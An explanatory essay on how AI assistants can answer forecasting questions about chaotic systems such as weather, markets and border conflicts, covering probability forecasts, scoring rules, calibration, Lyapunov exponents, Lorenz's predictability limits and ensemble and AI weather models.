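# How AI advisors should answer questions about chaotic systems

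## What a forecast is and when it adds information

A forecast is a statement about an outcome not yet observed, precise enough to compare later with what happened. Weather services, banks and foreign ministries have long issued forecasts, and statisticians and meteorologists have developed methods for judging how good they are. People now also ask AI assistants for forecasts, and because these general-purpose systems answer whatever their users ask, they end up acting as advisors.

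Some of those questions concern chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the outcome. The atmosphere is the standard example. This growth creates a prediction horizon, a lead time beyond which forecasts of a given kind do no better than the past record or the current market price. Markets and international crises may not strictly fit the definition of chaos, but they also have a prediction horizon.

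Suppose an assistant receives three questions. An investor asks where a stock index, now at 5,000, will be in 90 days. A couple asks whether it will rain at their outdoor wedding six weeks from now. Someone with family near a disputed border, where soldiers exchanged fire this morning, asks whether the clash will become a war within three months.

### The replies available

The assistant can answer each of them in several ways. The figures here are invented, to show the form of each reply.

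| Reply | Stock index | Wedding | Border clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | It will be at 5,200 | It will stay dry | There will be no war |
| Range | 80% chance of 4,500 to 5,500 | 80% chance of less than 5 mm of rain | 90% chance of fewer than 200 deaths |
| Probability | 55% chance of ending above today's level | 25% chance of rain | 4% chance of war |
| Baseline forecast | Today's level, with the usual 90-day spread around it | It rains there on 3 such dates in 10 | The share of past clashes that became wars |
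| Scenarios | A rate cut and a rally, or poor earnings and a fall | Settled high pressure, or a passing front | Talks, or retaliation and escalation |
| Refusal | I can't predict markets | I can't predict weather that far ahead | I can't predict wars |

A point forecast is a single value or outcome, without a range or a probability, and it is hard to say what the speaker has committed to. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a very volatile asset and compared forecasters over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always stated the true average for the next day. A "pessimist" knew nothing and always said 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician had a much lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61). This happened because the median of a distribution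 minimises absolute error while the mean minimises squared error, and this asset's median was less than half its mean. An investor who hears "the index will be at 5,200" therefore can't tell whether that is the speaker's mean, median or single most likely value.

The same problem has occurred in conflict forecasting. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) examines a forecasting contest whose scoring formula favoured point forecasts very close to "no change", whatever the forecaster thought about the chance of escalation. One remedy it proposes is to collect probabilities instead.

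A range commits the speaker to a width and to a hit rate. If the assistant gives 80% ranges, about one outcome in five should fall outside them, and a miss now and then is no disgrace. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe an interval score that charges for both. Written as a penalty, for a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is:

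penalty = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome misses the range adds ten to the penalty. Suppose the index closes at 5,300. A range of 4,500 to 5,500 contains the close, so its penalty is just its width, 1,000. An overconfident range of 4,900 to 5,100 misses by 200 points, so its penalty is 200 plus ten times 200, or 2,200. A very cautious range of 2,000 to 8,000 has a penalty of 6,000. A range with no stated probability can't be scored this way, because nobody can say how often the outcome should fall outside it.

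Giving a probability commits the speaker to a definition of the event. The US National Weather Service's *Product Guide* defines the probability of precipitation as the chance of at least 0.01 inches at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. A couple worried about a soaked marquee may care about 0.1 inches or more, which is less likely. The definition matters even more for the border clash, because researchers commonly count a conflict as a war once it reaches 1,000 battle deaths, and the person asking may have something much smaller in mind.

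Scenarios, however vivid, commit the speaker to very little. If the assistant lists talks and escalation as possibilities, it can claim to have foreseen either. Once the scenarios cover every outcome and carry probabilities that add up to 100%, they turn into a forecast distribution, a statement of how likely each possible outcome is. (A single probability, or a range with a stated chance, counts as one too.)

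### Baseline forecasts

A baseline forecast uses only past frequencies or the current market price. For the index, it uses today's level and the size of past 90-day moves, and for the wedding, it uses the weather record.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published such a record for Fourth of July rain in the article *Will it rain on your parade?* It puts the chance of at least a tenth of an inch at 10% or less across a large area from interior Washington to northwest New Mexico, and at 40 to 50% in southern Florida, based on observations from 1981 to 2010. NOAA pooled data from neighbouring dates, such as July 3 and 6, because their climate hardly differs from that of July 4 and a larger sample has less noise. The article recommends the weather forecast for events within 7 to 10 days, and the historical figures for events more than about a dozen days away, such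 as a wedding in six weeks.

Baselines need occasional updating. NCEI, the NOAA centre that compiles the official 30-year averages, found that the eastern two-thirds of the contiguous United States was wetter in 1991–2020 than in 1981–2010. Baselines also require judgement, and the border clash requires a good deal of it. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records the occasions between 1816 and 2014 on which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. A forecaster can count how many of them ended in war, but first has to decide whether to include every threat, only exchanges of fire, or only exchanges of fire between neighbours who have fought before. Each choice gives a different frequency, and the narrower ones rest on very few cases. A speaker who offers a baseline forecast is therefore vouching for the choice of comparison cases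 as well as the arithmetic.

### Calibration and informativeness

No single outcome can show that a 30% forecast was wrong, so probability forecasts have to be judged over many cases, first for calibration. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method calibrated if events that it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For example, if a calibrated assistant gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them.

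Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be calibrated over the years. But anyone who already knows the local climate learns nothing from these forecasts, because they never separate a wet day from a dry one. For forecasts to be informative, the stated probabilities should move away from the baseline, and the event should happen more often when the stated probability is higher.

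*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows that a calibration check can completely fail to distinguish a forecast that uses the current state of the atmosphere from one that uses only the long-run spread of outcomes. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation drew a number μ, representing the current state, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster saw μ and stated that second curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always stated the long-run spread of outcomes, a curve with mean 0 and variance 2. The calibration check recorded the percentile of the stated curve at which each outcome landed. If a forecaster is calibrated, those percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Both forecasters passed, but the climatological forecaster's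 90% range was about 4.7 units wide every time, against 3.3 for the ideal one. The paper's rule for comparing forecasters is therefore "the sharper the better, subject to calibration", where sharper means more concentrated.

The condition at the end of that rule matters, and average sharpness can also mislead. Gneiting and Raftery compared methods for producing 95% ranges for a series whose variability keeps changing. One method had almost perfect coverage, 94.98%, and the narrowest ranges on average, but its ranges shrank to a single point when the series was most unpredictable. Its interval score was worse than that of a method whose ranges widened as uncertainty grew. An assistant could fail in the same way by giving sensible ranges most of the time but a confident single number when a range matters most.

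Forecasts can also be informative without being calibrated. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%, and only about half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters were badly overconfident, but they could tell wetter days from drier ones, and a user who knew their habits could have corrected the numbers. A similar correction wouldn't help the forecaster who says 30% every day, because that forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

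### The Brier score and skill

Brier's score puts both qualities into one number. In its modern form, for n forecasts of a yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster that is always certain of the wrong outcome scores 1. This is a proper scoring rule because a forecaster minimizes its expected score by stating the probability it believes.

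The score alone does not show whether a forecaster knows anything, because some events are easier than others. Someone who gives every border clash a 1% chance of war, in a world where 1% of them become wars, gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks superb. Skill corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with the baseline on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

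A skill of 1 is perfection and 0 means the forecaster added nothing to the baseline. Below 0, the user would have done better with the baseline. Take five forecasts of rain in the town where it rains on 30% of days:

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's squared error | Baseline's squared error (always 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Rain | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Dry | 0.01 | 0.09 |
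| 3 | 0.4 | Dry | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.2 | Rain | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Dry | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.182 | 0.25 |

The skill is 1 − 0.182/0.25, or about 0.27. Most of the forecaster's penalty comes from day 4, when rain fell after a forecast of 20%. Someone who announces "dry" with certainty every day is right on three days out of five but scores 0.40, for a skill of −0.6. The negative skill means that these forecasts are worse than the reference forecast, even though most of them are right.

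Five days of forecasts show very little about skill. If day 4 had stayed dry, the same five forecasts would have had a skill score of about 0.64. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists under the World Meteorological Organization, warns that skill scores are unstable on small samples and that a fair test needs more forecasts when the event is rarer. Because wars are rare, this makes it seriously difficult to test forecasts of them.

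Brier's worked example had ten forecasts. His original scale runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are twice the modern ones. The forecaster scored 0.19 and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, which makes the skill about 0.55. Brier also recognized that a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by stating the long-run frequencies, rather than by naming the more common outcome every time.

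The reason becomes clear when the score is taken apart. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, showed in 1973 that if one groups forecasts by their stated probability,

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and the frequency observed there. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency f, and it measures informativeness. Uncertainty is f × (1 − f), which depends on the event and is the same for every forecaster. The person who always says 30% has no miscalibration and no resolution, so their score is just the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The baseline also scores 0.21, so this person's skill is zero.

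Long-range forecasts can be useful even when their skill is small. *CPC Weeks 3-4 Temperature and Precipitation Outlooks* (Gottschalck, 2026) reports on ten years of official US outlooks for three to four weeks ahead. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the outlooks averaged +37 for temperature and +13 for precipitation. With two equally likely categories, a score of +13 means roughly 56 or 57 correct forecasts in 100, compared with 50 from guessing. The precipitation outlooks predict whether a whole two-week period will be wetter or drier than normal, so they are much less useful to a couple planning for one afternoon.

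### Refusing a point forecast and refusing to answer

*Understanding NOAA's monthly and seasonal climate outlooks* explains that NOAA's forecasters give the chances that a month or season will fall in the top, middle or bottom third of the local record, rather than predicting how warm or wet it will be. A typical outlook might be 40% for well above normal (the top third), 33.3% for near normal and 26.7% for well below. Where the forecasters see no influence that favours any outcome, or see conflicting influences, they mark the map "equal chances" and give each third 33.3%.

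"Equal chances" has zero skill because it is the baseline, but it is still an answer. Unlike a blank map, it shows a farmer how often each outcome has come up and that the experts currently have no reason to shift those odds.

Skill measures how much a forecaster improves on the baseline, and the person asking often does not know the baseline. A couple who chose their wedding date because "it never rains in July" will learn a lot from hearing that it rains there on three July days in ten, and may well book a marquee. Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it agrees with what happens, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. The wedding forecast is closer to the reverse case, because it has no skill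 but can still improve the couple's decision.

Murphy also asked for consistency, meaning that a forecast should match the forecaster's best judgement. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy as calling the omission of uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". An assistant that puts the chance of rain at 30% but tells the couple "it will stay dry" misreports its judgement, even if the day turns out dry. If it says only "I can't predict that", it avoids false certainty but withholds the useful 30% estimate.

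Abstention usually means declining to give the answer asked for, which covers two different replies. One assistant tells the couple only that it can't predict the weather six weeks ahead. Another also declines to give a point forecast, but still answers the couple by saying that nobody can predict that afternoon's weather yet, that it rains there on about three in ten such dates, and that a forecast will be worth checking in the last week or so before the wedding.

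## Chaos and the prediction horizon

An assistant that tells the couple "nobody can predict that afternoon's weather yet" is making a claim about the atmosphere as well as about itself. The claim about the atmosphere rests on chaos theory. Until the 19th century, according to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, physicists tacitly assumed that knowing a system's starting state approximately was enough to know its later state approximately. The motions of planets and comets gave them little reason to doubt this. Discoveries culminating in a 1963 paper by the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that the assumption often fails.

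### What makes a system chaotic

Mathematicians use several definitions of chaos. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (Almomani and Ajjarapu, 2026) uses a common one, in which a system with fixed rules is chaotic if its path stays within bounds, never repeats itself, and depends so sensitively on the starting state that two paths that start very close together separate exponentially.

All three conditions matter. The gap between two savings accounts with slightly different balances and the same interest rate also grows exponentially, but the balances grow without bound and are easy to predict. Someone who knows a balance to within 1% today will know it to within 1% in fifty years. A pendulum clock's motion stays within bounds but repeats, so it isn't chaotic either.

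Lorenz (1963) showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that a system that stays within bounds must amplify small differences if it has settled into its long-run behaviour and still never repeats. Such a system must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If small differences always stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same path as the first time and go on nearly repeating itself for ever. Because every real observation contains some error, Lorenz concluded that it may well be impossible to predict the exact state of such a system far ahead.

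### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which nearby paths separate. If two paths start a tiny distance δ apart, the distance after time t is roughly δ × e^(λt). The exact definition is:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ → 0) of (1/t) × ln(distance at time t ÷ δ)

The limit of zero starting distance has to be taken before the limit of infinite time. Two paths in a bounded system can't get further apart than the width of the system, so with a fixed starting distance, the average growth rate over infinite time would be zero. When λ is positive, errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each period of length 1/λ, known as the Lyapunov time.

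The prediction horizon follows in two lines. Let δ now be the error in measuring the starting state and Δ the largest error the user can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ:

δ × e^(λT) = Δ

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurement extends it only a little. The logistic map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, shows how little. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule "next x = r × x × (1 − x)", here with r = 4. Writing x as sin²θ makes it possible to find the map's Lyapunov exponent, λ. The rule turns sin²θ into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, along with any error in the angle, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

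With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln(100,000)/ln 2, or about 17 steps. Here are two runs that start one millionth apart:

| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30000 | 0.30000 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.17695 | 0.15051 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.94178 | 0.03313 | 0.91 |

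The gap first passes 0.1 at step 18. The exponent is an average, so individual runs can reach the tolerance somewhat earlier or later than the formula's estimate.

If someone measures the starting value a thousand times more accurately, to within one billionth, the horizon moves from about 17 steps to about 27. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, which cancels the improvement. Another thousandfold improvement would add another ten steps.

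Almomani and Ajjarapu describe the formula as an upper bound on how far ahead any method can stay accurate, and report that researchers have used it to bound forecasts of daily peak electricity demand in Tunisia. But Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) stress in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the formula is valid only while both the initial error and the tolerable error are tiny. In the logistic map, where x ranges only from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 is already questionable. The condition fails much more badly in a turbulent fluid.

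### Lorenz's stronger claim

The formula implies that a forecaster can in principle reach any horizon by measuring precisely enough. In 1969, however, Lorenz proposed that in some fluids with many scales of motion, the predictable interval "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), in *Beyond chaos*, complain that physicists and mathematicians have widely misread this paper as an application of the 1963 one, although Lorenz carefully distinguished them. According to *The real butterfly effect*, the 1969 limit is also what Lorenz meant by his famous phrase about the butterfly.

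The argument depends on how quickly eddies of different sizes change. In turbulence, the typical speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. Its turnover time, which is its size divided by its speed, is therefore proportional to size^(2/3). Halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

Suppose that an error takes about one turnover time to ruin the forecast of eddies of a given size, and then spreads to eddies twice as large. If τ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in extremely small eddies reaches the top and ruins the whole forecast after:

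T = τ × (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + 2^(−6/3) + …)

T = τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ

This geometric series has a finite sum even with infinitely many terms. The exact multiple of τ depends on the rough assumption that each step takes one turnover time, but whether the sum is finite does not.

If the largest eddies turn over in one day and the observations are perfect except for eddies an eighth the size of the largest and smaller, the forecast lasts about 2.28 days. If the errors are confined to eddies a thousandth the size of the largest, it lasts about 2.69 days. All further improvements combined add less than half an hour. Each halving of the scale of the errors adds only 63% as much time as the one before, whereas in the logistic map each halving of the initial error added one more step.

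The sum is infinite for some fluids. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) writes the terms as 2^(−βj), where j counts the halvings and β depends on how steeply kinetic energy falls off towards smaller scales. On the usual logarithmic plot of energy against scale, a slope of −5/3 gives β = 2/3, the case above. Lorenz expected a slope of −3 to give β = 0. Every term would then equal 1 and the sum would be infinite, so better measurement could extend the forecast indefinitely. When Leung and colleagues ran his model at that slope, they found β = 0.05, and simulations of the full two-dimensional equation gave 0.24. Both values imply a finite limit, though 0.05 is very close to zero. The limit disappears for slopes steeper than −3.

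Lorenz's argument faces two serious objections. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main complaint about his model is that it combined equations for a two-dimensional fluid with a −5/3 energy slope. Leung and colleagues accept the mismatch, but cite later work showing that predictability depends much more on the slope than on the type of dynamics.

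The second objection comes from a theorem about the standard equations of a two-dimensional viscous fluid. Mathematicians have proved that a small enough initial error stays small for any chosen length of time, which seems to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two through viscosity, which smooths out the motion at very small scales. A forecaster who could measure the fluid down to those scales would be back in ordinary chaos, where more precise measurements allow longer forecasts, but nobody can measure the atmosphere that finely.

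The formula that Valadão and colleagues derive shows that reducing the initial error is a hopeless way to extend a wind forecast. The Reynolds number, which measures how turbulent a flow is, is about a billion or more for ordinary wind. At that value, adding one turnover time of the largest eddies to the forecast would require an initial error smaller by a factor of more than 10^13,000. Long before the error became that small, the random motion of molecules would disturb the air more than the error did. The researchers simulated the effect of this molecular noise in a simplified model of turbulence. Two copies that started identically but received different noise drew apart, and once the gap was as large as ordinary eddies, it grew just as it did between noise-free copies that started slightly different.

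The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a prediction limit that better instruments can't remove. In Lorenz's model, the limit for the atmosphere was slightly over two weeks, but researchers still dispute the figure.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Past the horizon, a forecaster can't use today's state to predict the later one, but may still know a lot about the system. In the logistic map, x always stays between 0 and 1. For almost any starting value, it also spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, because repeated doubling spreads the angle θ evenly. A forecaster who measured the starting value to one millionth can't predict x at step 1,000, but can make a calibrated forecast that it has a 20% chance of being below 0.1. Lorenz noted that turbulent fluids are also irregular in their details, while their statistics often behave in an orderly way. The couple's baseline of rain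 on three such dates in ten is a statistic of this kind.

Some variables also change slowly enough to remain predictable after the details no longer are. Leung and colleagues attribute predictability beyond the two-week range mainly to averaging over time and to slowly varying parts of the climate system. This helps explain why official US outlooks for three to four weeks ahead have some skill.

The Solar System has a long prediction horizon even though its orbits are chaotic, because its Lyapunov time is around 5 million years. If astronomers misplace the Earth by 15 metres, that error must grow by a factor of 10 billion to reach 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun. The formula gives 5 million × ln(10^10), or about 115 million years. This agrees well with a 1989 result by the astronomer Jacques Laskar, who found that a 15-metre error would make the Earth's position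 in its orbit unpredictable after just over 100 million years. In practice, detailed calculations are limited to a few tens of millions of years because astronomers can't exactly measure the effects of asteroids and other influences.

Astronomers can still give probabilities beyond that horizon, even though they can't say where each planet will be. In 2008 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 futures of the Solar System, shifting Mercury's starting position by about a metre from one to the next. In 20 of them Mercury entered a dangerous orbit, which often ended in a collision with Venus or the Sun. A fair answer to "will Mercury be thrown off course?" is therefore "probably not, but there is a chance of about 1%".

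A user who knows only that a system is chaotic can't tell how far ahead it can be forecast. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guaranteeing the atmosphere's eventual loss of predictability doesn't establish how fast that loss happens. The tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion has a Lyapunov time of 36 days, while that of the planets' orbits is tens of millions of times longer.

### Four reasons a question may be unanswerable

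Chaos is only one of the reasons why an assistant may be unable to give a confident prediction.

| Reason | What stands in the way | What better measurement would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Small errors in the starting state grow | Extend the horizon, usually by a little |
| Randomness | Nothing measurable beforehand settles the outcome | Nothing |
| Reflexivity | People react to the forecast and change the outcome | Often little, since people react more to a forecast they trust |
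| The advisor's ignorance | The advisor lacks data or methods that others have or could get | Possibly settle the question |

In 1965, Lorenz gave a similar list of reasons why weather forecasts might fail: the atmosphere is not deterministic, the observations are inadequate, or the forecasting procedures are. He thought it was easy to argue against determinism, because people affect the weather by building artificial lakes and clearing forests, so the weather can be deterministic only if human behaviour is too. But he doubted that indeterminism explained much of the failure, given how much was wrong with the observations and procedures.

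In practice, an AI advisor should distinguish irreducible uncertainty, which would remain for any forecaster using attainable data and methods, from the ignorance of a particular forecaster. Six weeks before the wedding, the assistant and the national weather service are in nearly the same position, so the assistant can fairly reply that nobody can know. By the evening before, the weather service has a good forecast, but an assistant without internet access does not. The assistant should then say that it doesn't know and refer the couple to the weather service.

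The boundary between irreducible uncertainty and ordinary ignorance can move, because new satellites or better models can make it possible to reduce uncertainty that seemed irreducible. Lorenz's 1969 argument gives grounds for thinking that some uncertainty will remain irreducible despite such improvements.

**A coin toss** is the usual example of randomness, but the coin obeys the laws of mechanics and its flight isn't chaotic. Suppose it spins 20 times a second for half a second, making ten full turns. If someone misjudges the spin rate by 5%, their prediction is off by half a turn, so they pick the wrong face. The result is very sensitive to the spin rate, but the error grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially, so the Lyapunov exponent of the flight is zero. A machine that tossed the coin identically each time could make the result predictable. People watching an ordinary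 toss can't measure the spin in time, so for them 50% is the right answer. It is still right after the coin has landed under someone's hand, although the uncertainty is now pure ignorance and lifting the hand removes it. The probability alone therefore doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

**An earthquake** is harder to classify. Stress builds up along a fault until a patch of rock slips. Whether the slip stops there or grows into a major earthquake depends on stresses and weaknesses kilometres underground, which nobody can measure in detail. Simple fault models can behave chaotically, but that doesn't show how much of the difficulty of predicting real earthquakes comes from chaos and how much from missing data. Reflexivity plays no part, since a fault doesn't respond to forecasts. An assistant can say that no reliable method exists for predicting the day of a major earthquake,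 and give the long-run rate for the region. Saying that chaos makes such a method impossible would overstate the evidence.

**A stock price** is hard to predict for several of these reasons. It will respond to news that nobody has yet, which is effectively random to a forecaster. It is also reflexive, because traders who believe a forecast of a rise will buy now and move today's price. An assistant may also lack basic information, such as this morning's price. A confident 90-day point forecast is therefore unjustified, whether or not prices are chaotic in the strict sense.

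### Why people use "chaotic" loosely

In ordinary speech, "chaos" meant disorder long before it had a mathematical meaning. Lorenz didn't use the word in his 1963 paper, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. The butterfly image has broadened the idea to cover almost any small cause with a large effect.

AI assistants do this too. Valadão and colleagues asked a couple of AI systems to explain the butterfly effect in simple terms. The answers had the core idea, but also some vague or imprecise statements. They included the example of a person who leaves home two minutes late, misses a bus, meets someone different and ends up in another job. Nobody has the equations of a person's life, so there is no exponent to calculate and no way to tell chaos from bad luck. When the researchers put the question in more mathematical terms, the answers became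 much more rigorous.

Researchers can also be too quick to call a system chaotic. Almomani and Ajjarapu describe a common procedure for forecasting electricity demand, wind speed and power prices. It begins by estimating a Lyapunov exponent from past data and treating a positive result as confirmation of chaos. They warn that a positive exponent is necessary for chaos but not sufficient. Noise is one reason for caution. In turbulence simulations by Valadão and colleagues, random noise made very small differences grow extremely fast, so a high growth rate in real data may come from noise rather than chaos.

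The loose use of "chaotic" does most harm to people seeking an assistant's advice when it hides ignorance. For example, "The weather is chaotic" is always true, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

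## Weather beyond two weeks

The two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's argument that a limit must exist. In 1966 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney was studying whether observing the whole atmosphere was feasible. Its members ran existing computer models from slightly different starting states and measured how fast the runs diverged. In a model built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa at UCLA, small differences doubled in about five days. The panel put the limit for forecasting the detailed state of the atmosphere at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

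At that rate an error doubles 2.8 times in fourteen days, growing sevenfold. The estimate therefore depended on how large the errors in the starting state were in the 1960s. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) points out that readers could have concluded that better observations would keep pushing the limit back. Only Lorenz's work three years later suggested otherwise.

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) compares the figure to Moore's Law, the rule of thumb about how fast computer chips improve, because both extrapolate from limited observations and neither is fundamental physics. Other estimates from the 1960s were longer. In one set of runs from the 1966 study, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere disappeared after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the form of the initial error. Lorenz wrote of "perhaps three weeks".

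Later models gave shorter doubling times of three days in 1969, about two in 1982 and as little as 1.5 in 2002. Shorter doubling times alone would have brought the horizon closer, but forecasts became useful further ahead because satellites and better methods reduced the starting errors and the models improved. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018) report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best single forecasts were useful to about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Forecasters call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal, on a map of the large-scale pressure pattern, is at least 0.6.

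### How ensemble forecasting works

A single forecast doesn't show how far it can be trusted. Since 1992, weather centres have therefore also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The procedure has five steps:

1. The centre combines observations with a recent short forecast to make its best estimate of the atmosphere's current state.
2. It makes alternative estimates by changing the observations and the short forecast slightly, by about as much as they are likely to be wrong.
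3. It runs the model forward from each estimate. Many centres also vary how the model represents clouds and other processes too small for its grid.
4. It corrects for known biases, such as a tendency to make a region too wet in summer.
5. It counts outcomes. If 40 of 50 runs bring rain to the wedding venue on Saturday, the chance of rain is about 80%.

The main ensemble at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, consists of fifty runs, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. Some AI weather models work differently, starting every run from the same state and feeding in different random numbers. They have learned from past weather how widely the outcomes should vary.

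The spread of the runs shows where the horizon lies on a given day. Suppose the afternoon temperature at the venue on the wedding date has a standard deviation of 4°C from year to year. If the runs for ten days ahead have a standard deviation of 2°C, the forecast has narrowed the possibilities. If they have a standard deviation of 4°C and centre on the normal temperature, they differ as much as randomly chosen years do, and the forecast has reached its horizon for temperature. Next week the same model might reach that point two days sooner or later, because some weather patterns amplify errors faster than others. This assumes that the ensemble is calibrated, because if its runs agree too closely, the horizon will look further away than it is.

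Ensembles also stay useful for longer than single forecasts, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Let σ² be the variance of the weather around its normal value, and let r be the correlation between a single run and what actually happens. If the runs vary as much as real weather does, the expected squared errors are:

- always forecasting the normal value: σ²
- a single run: 2(1 − r)σ²
- the average of a large, well-calibrated ensemble: (1 − r)σ²

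A single run does worse than the baseline when r is below 0.5, and its squared error is twice the baseline's when r reaches zero. The ensemble average beats the baseline whenever r is above zero. At a lead time where r is 0.2, a single run has a skill of −0.6, while the ensemble average has a skill of 0.2.

Buizza and Leutbecher used this advantage to measure the horizon again, defining it as the lead time at which an ensemble stops scoring better than the historical distribution. Their scoring rule in effect applies the Brier score at every possible threshold ("below 10°C", "below 11°C" and so on). Over a year of ECMWF forecasts, the horizon was 16 to 23 days for conditions at one place and moment, and considerably longer for averages over time or over larger areas.

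This is consistent with the ten-day figure for single forecasts. Buizza and Leutbecher asked when the last statistically detectable advantage disappears. An advantage can be detectable over a year of forecasts but far too small to help a couple choose between a garden and a hall.

### How much better starting data could add

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much further the forecast horizon could be extended. They ran ten-member ensembles with ECMWF's 9-kilometre model from three winter and three summer dates, once with realistic starting errors and once with errors a tenth as large. Future observations will probably not reduce the errors that far. The ensemble spread stopped growing after 10 to 12 days with realistic errors and after 14 to 15 days with the smaller ones.

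For example, a forecast started 15 days before the cold surge that hit northern Europe in January 2016 missed it. A second run began from a state that differed from the first by far less than the usual observing error. It predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or a little above.

Better starting data would extend forecasts by up to five days. Halving the error in that data would add about two days, and cutting it by 20% would add one. Small weather systems have much shorter forecast limits, even with nearly perfect data: less than 3 days for features under 200 kilometres across, less than 5 days for those under 400 kilometres and less than 10 days for those under 1,000 kilometres.

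These estimates assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. A separate US model with a 3-kilometre grid gave similar error growth, though Zhang and colleagues could do only one pair of runs. Žagar and Szunyogh disputed the method, and the *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defended it.

### The challenge from AI weather models

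AI weather models have reopened the question of whether forecasts can be useful beyond two weeks. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and the model makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in. Because it is a neural network, researchers can calculate how a small change in the starting state would alter the forecast's error days later.

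Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this to search for better starting states. They ran GraphCast from the standard estimate for a given time, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then extending the period three days at a time until it reached 14 days. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020.

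At ten days the average squared error fell by 86%, and the worst case improved by 77%. In a subset of 61 cases, the researchers used higher numerical precision and fitted 32 days. Those forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts are at 5. They stayed above the 0.6 threshold out to 27.5 days and had statistically significant skill out to 33 days.

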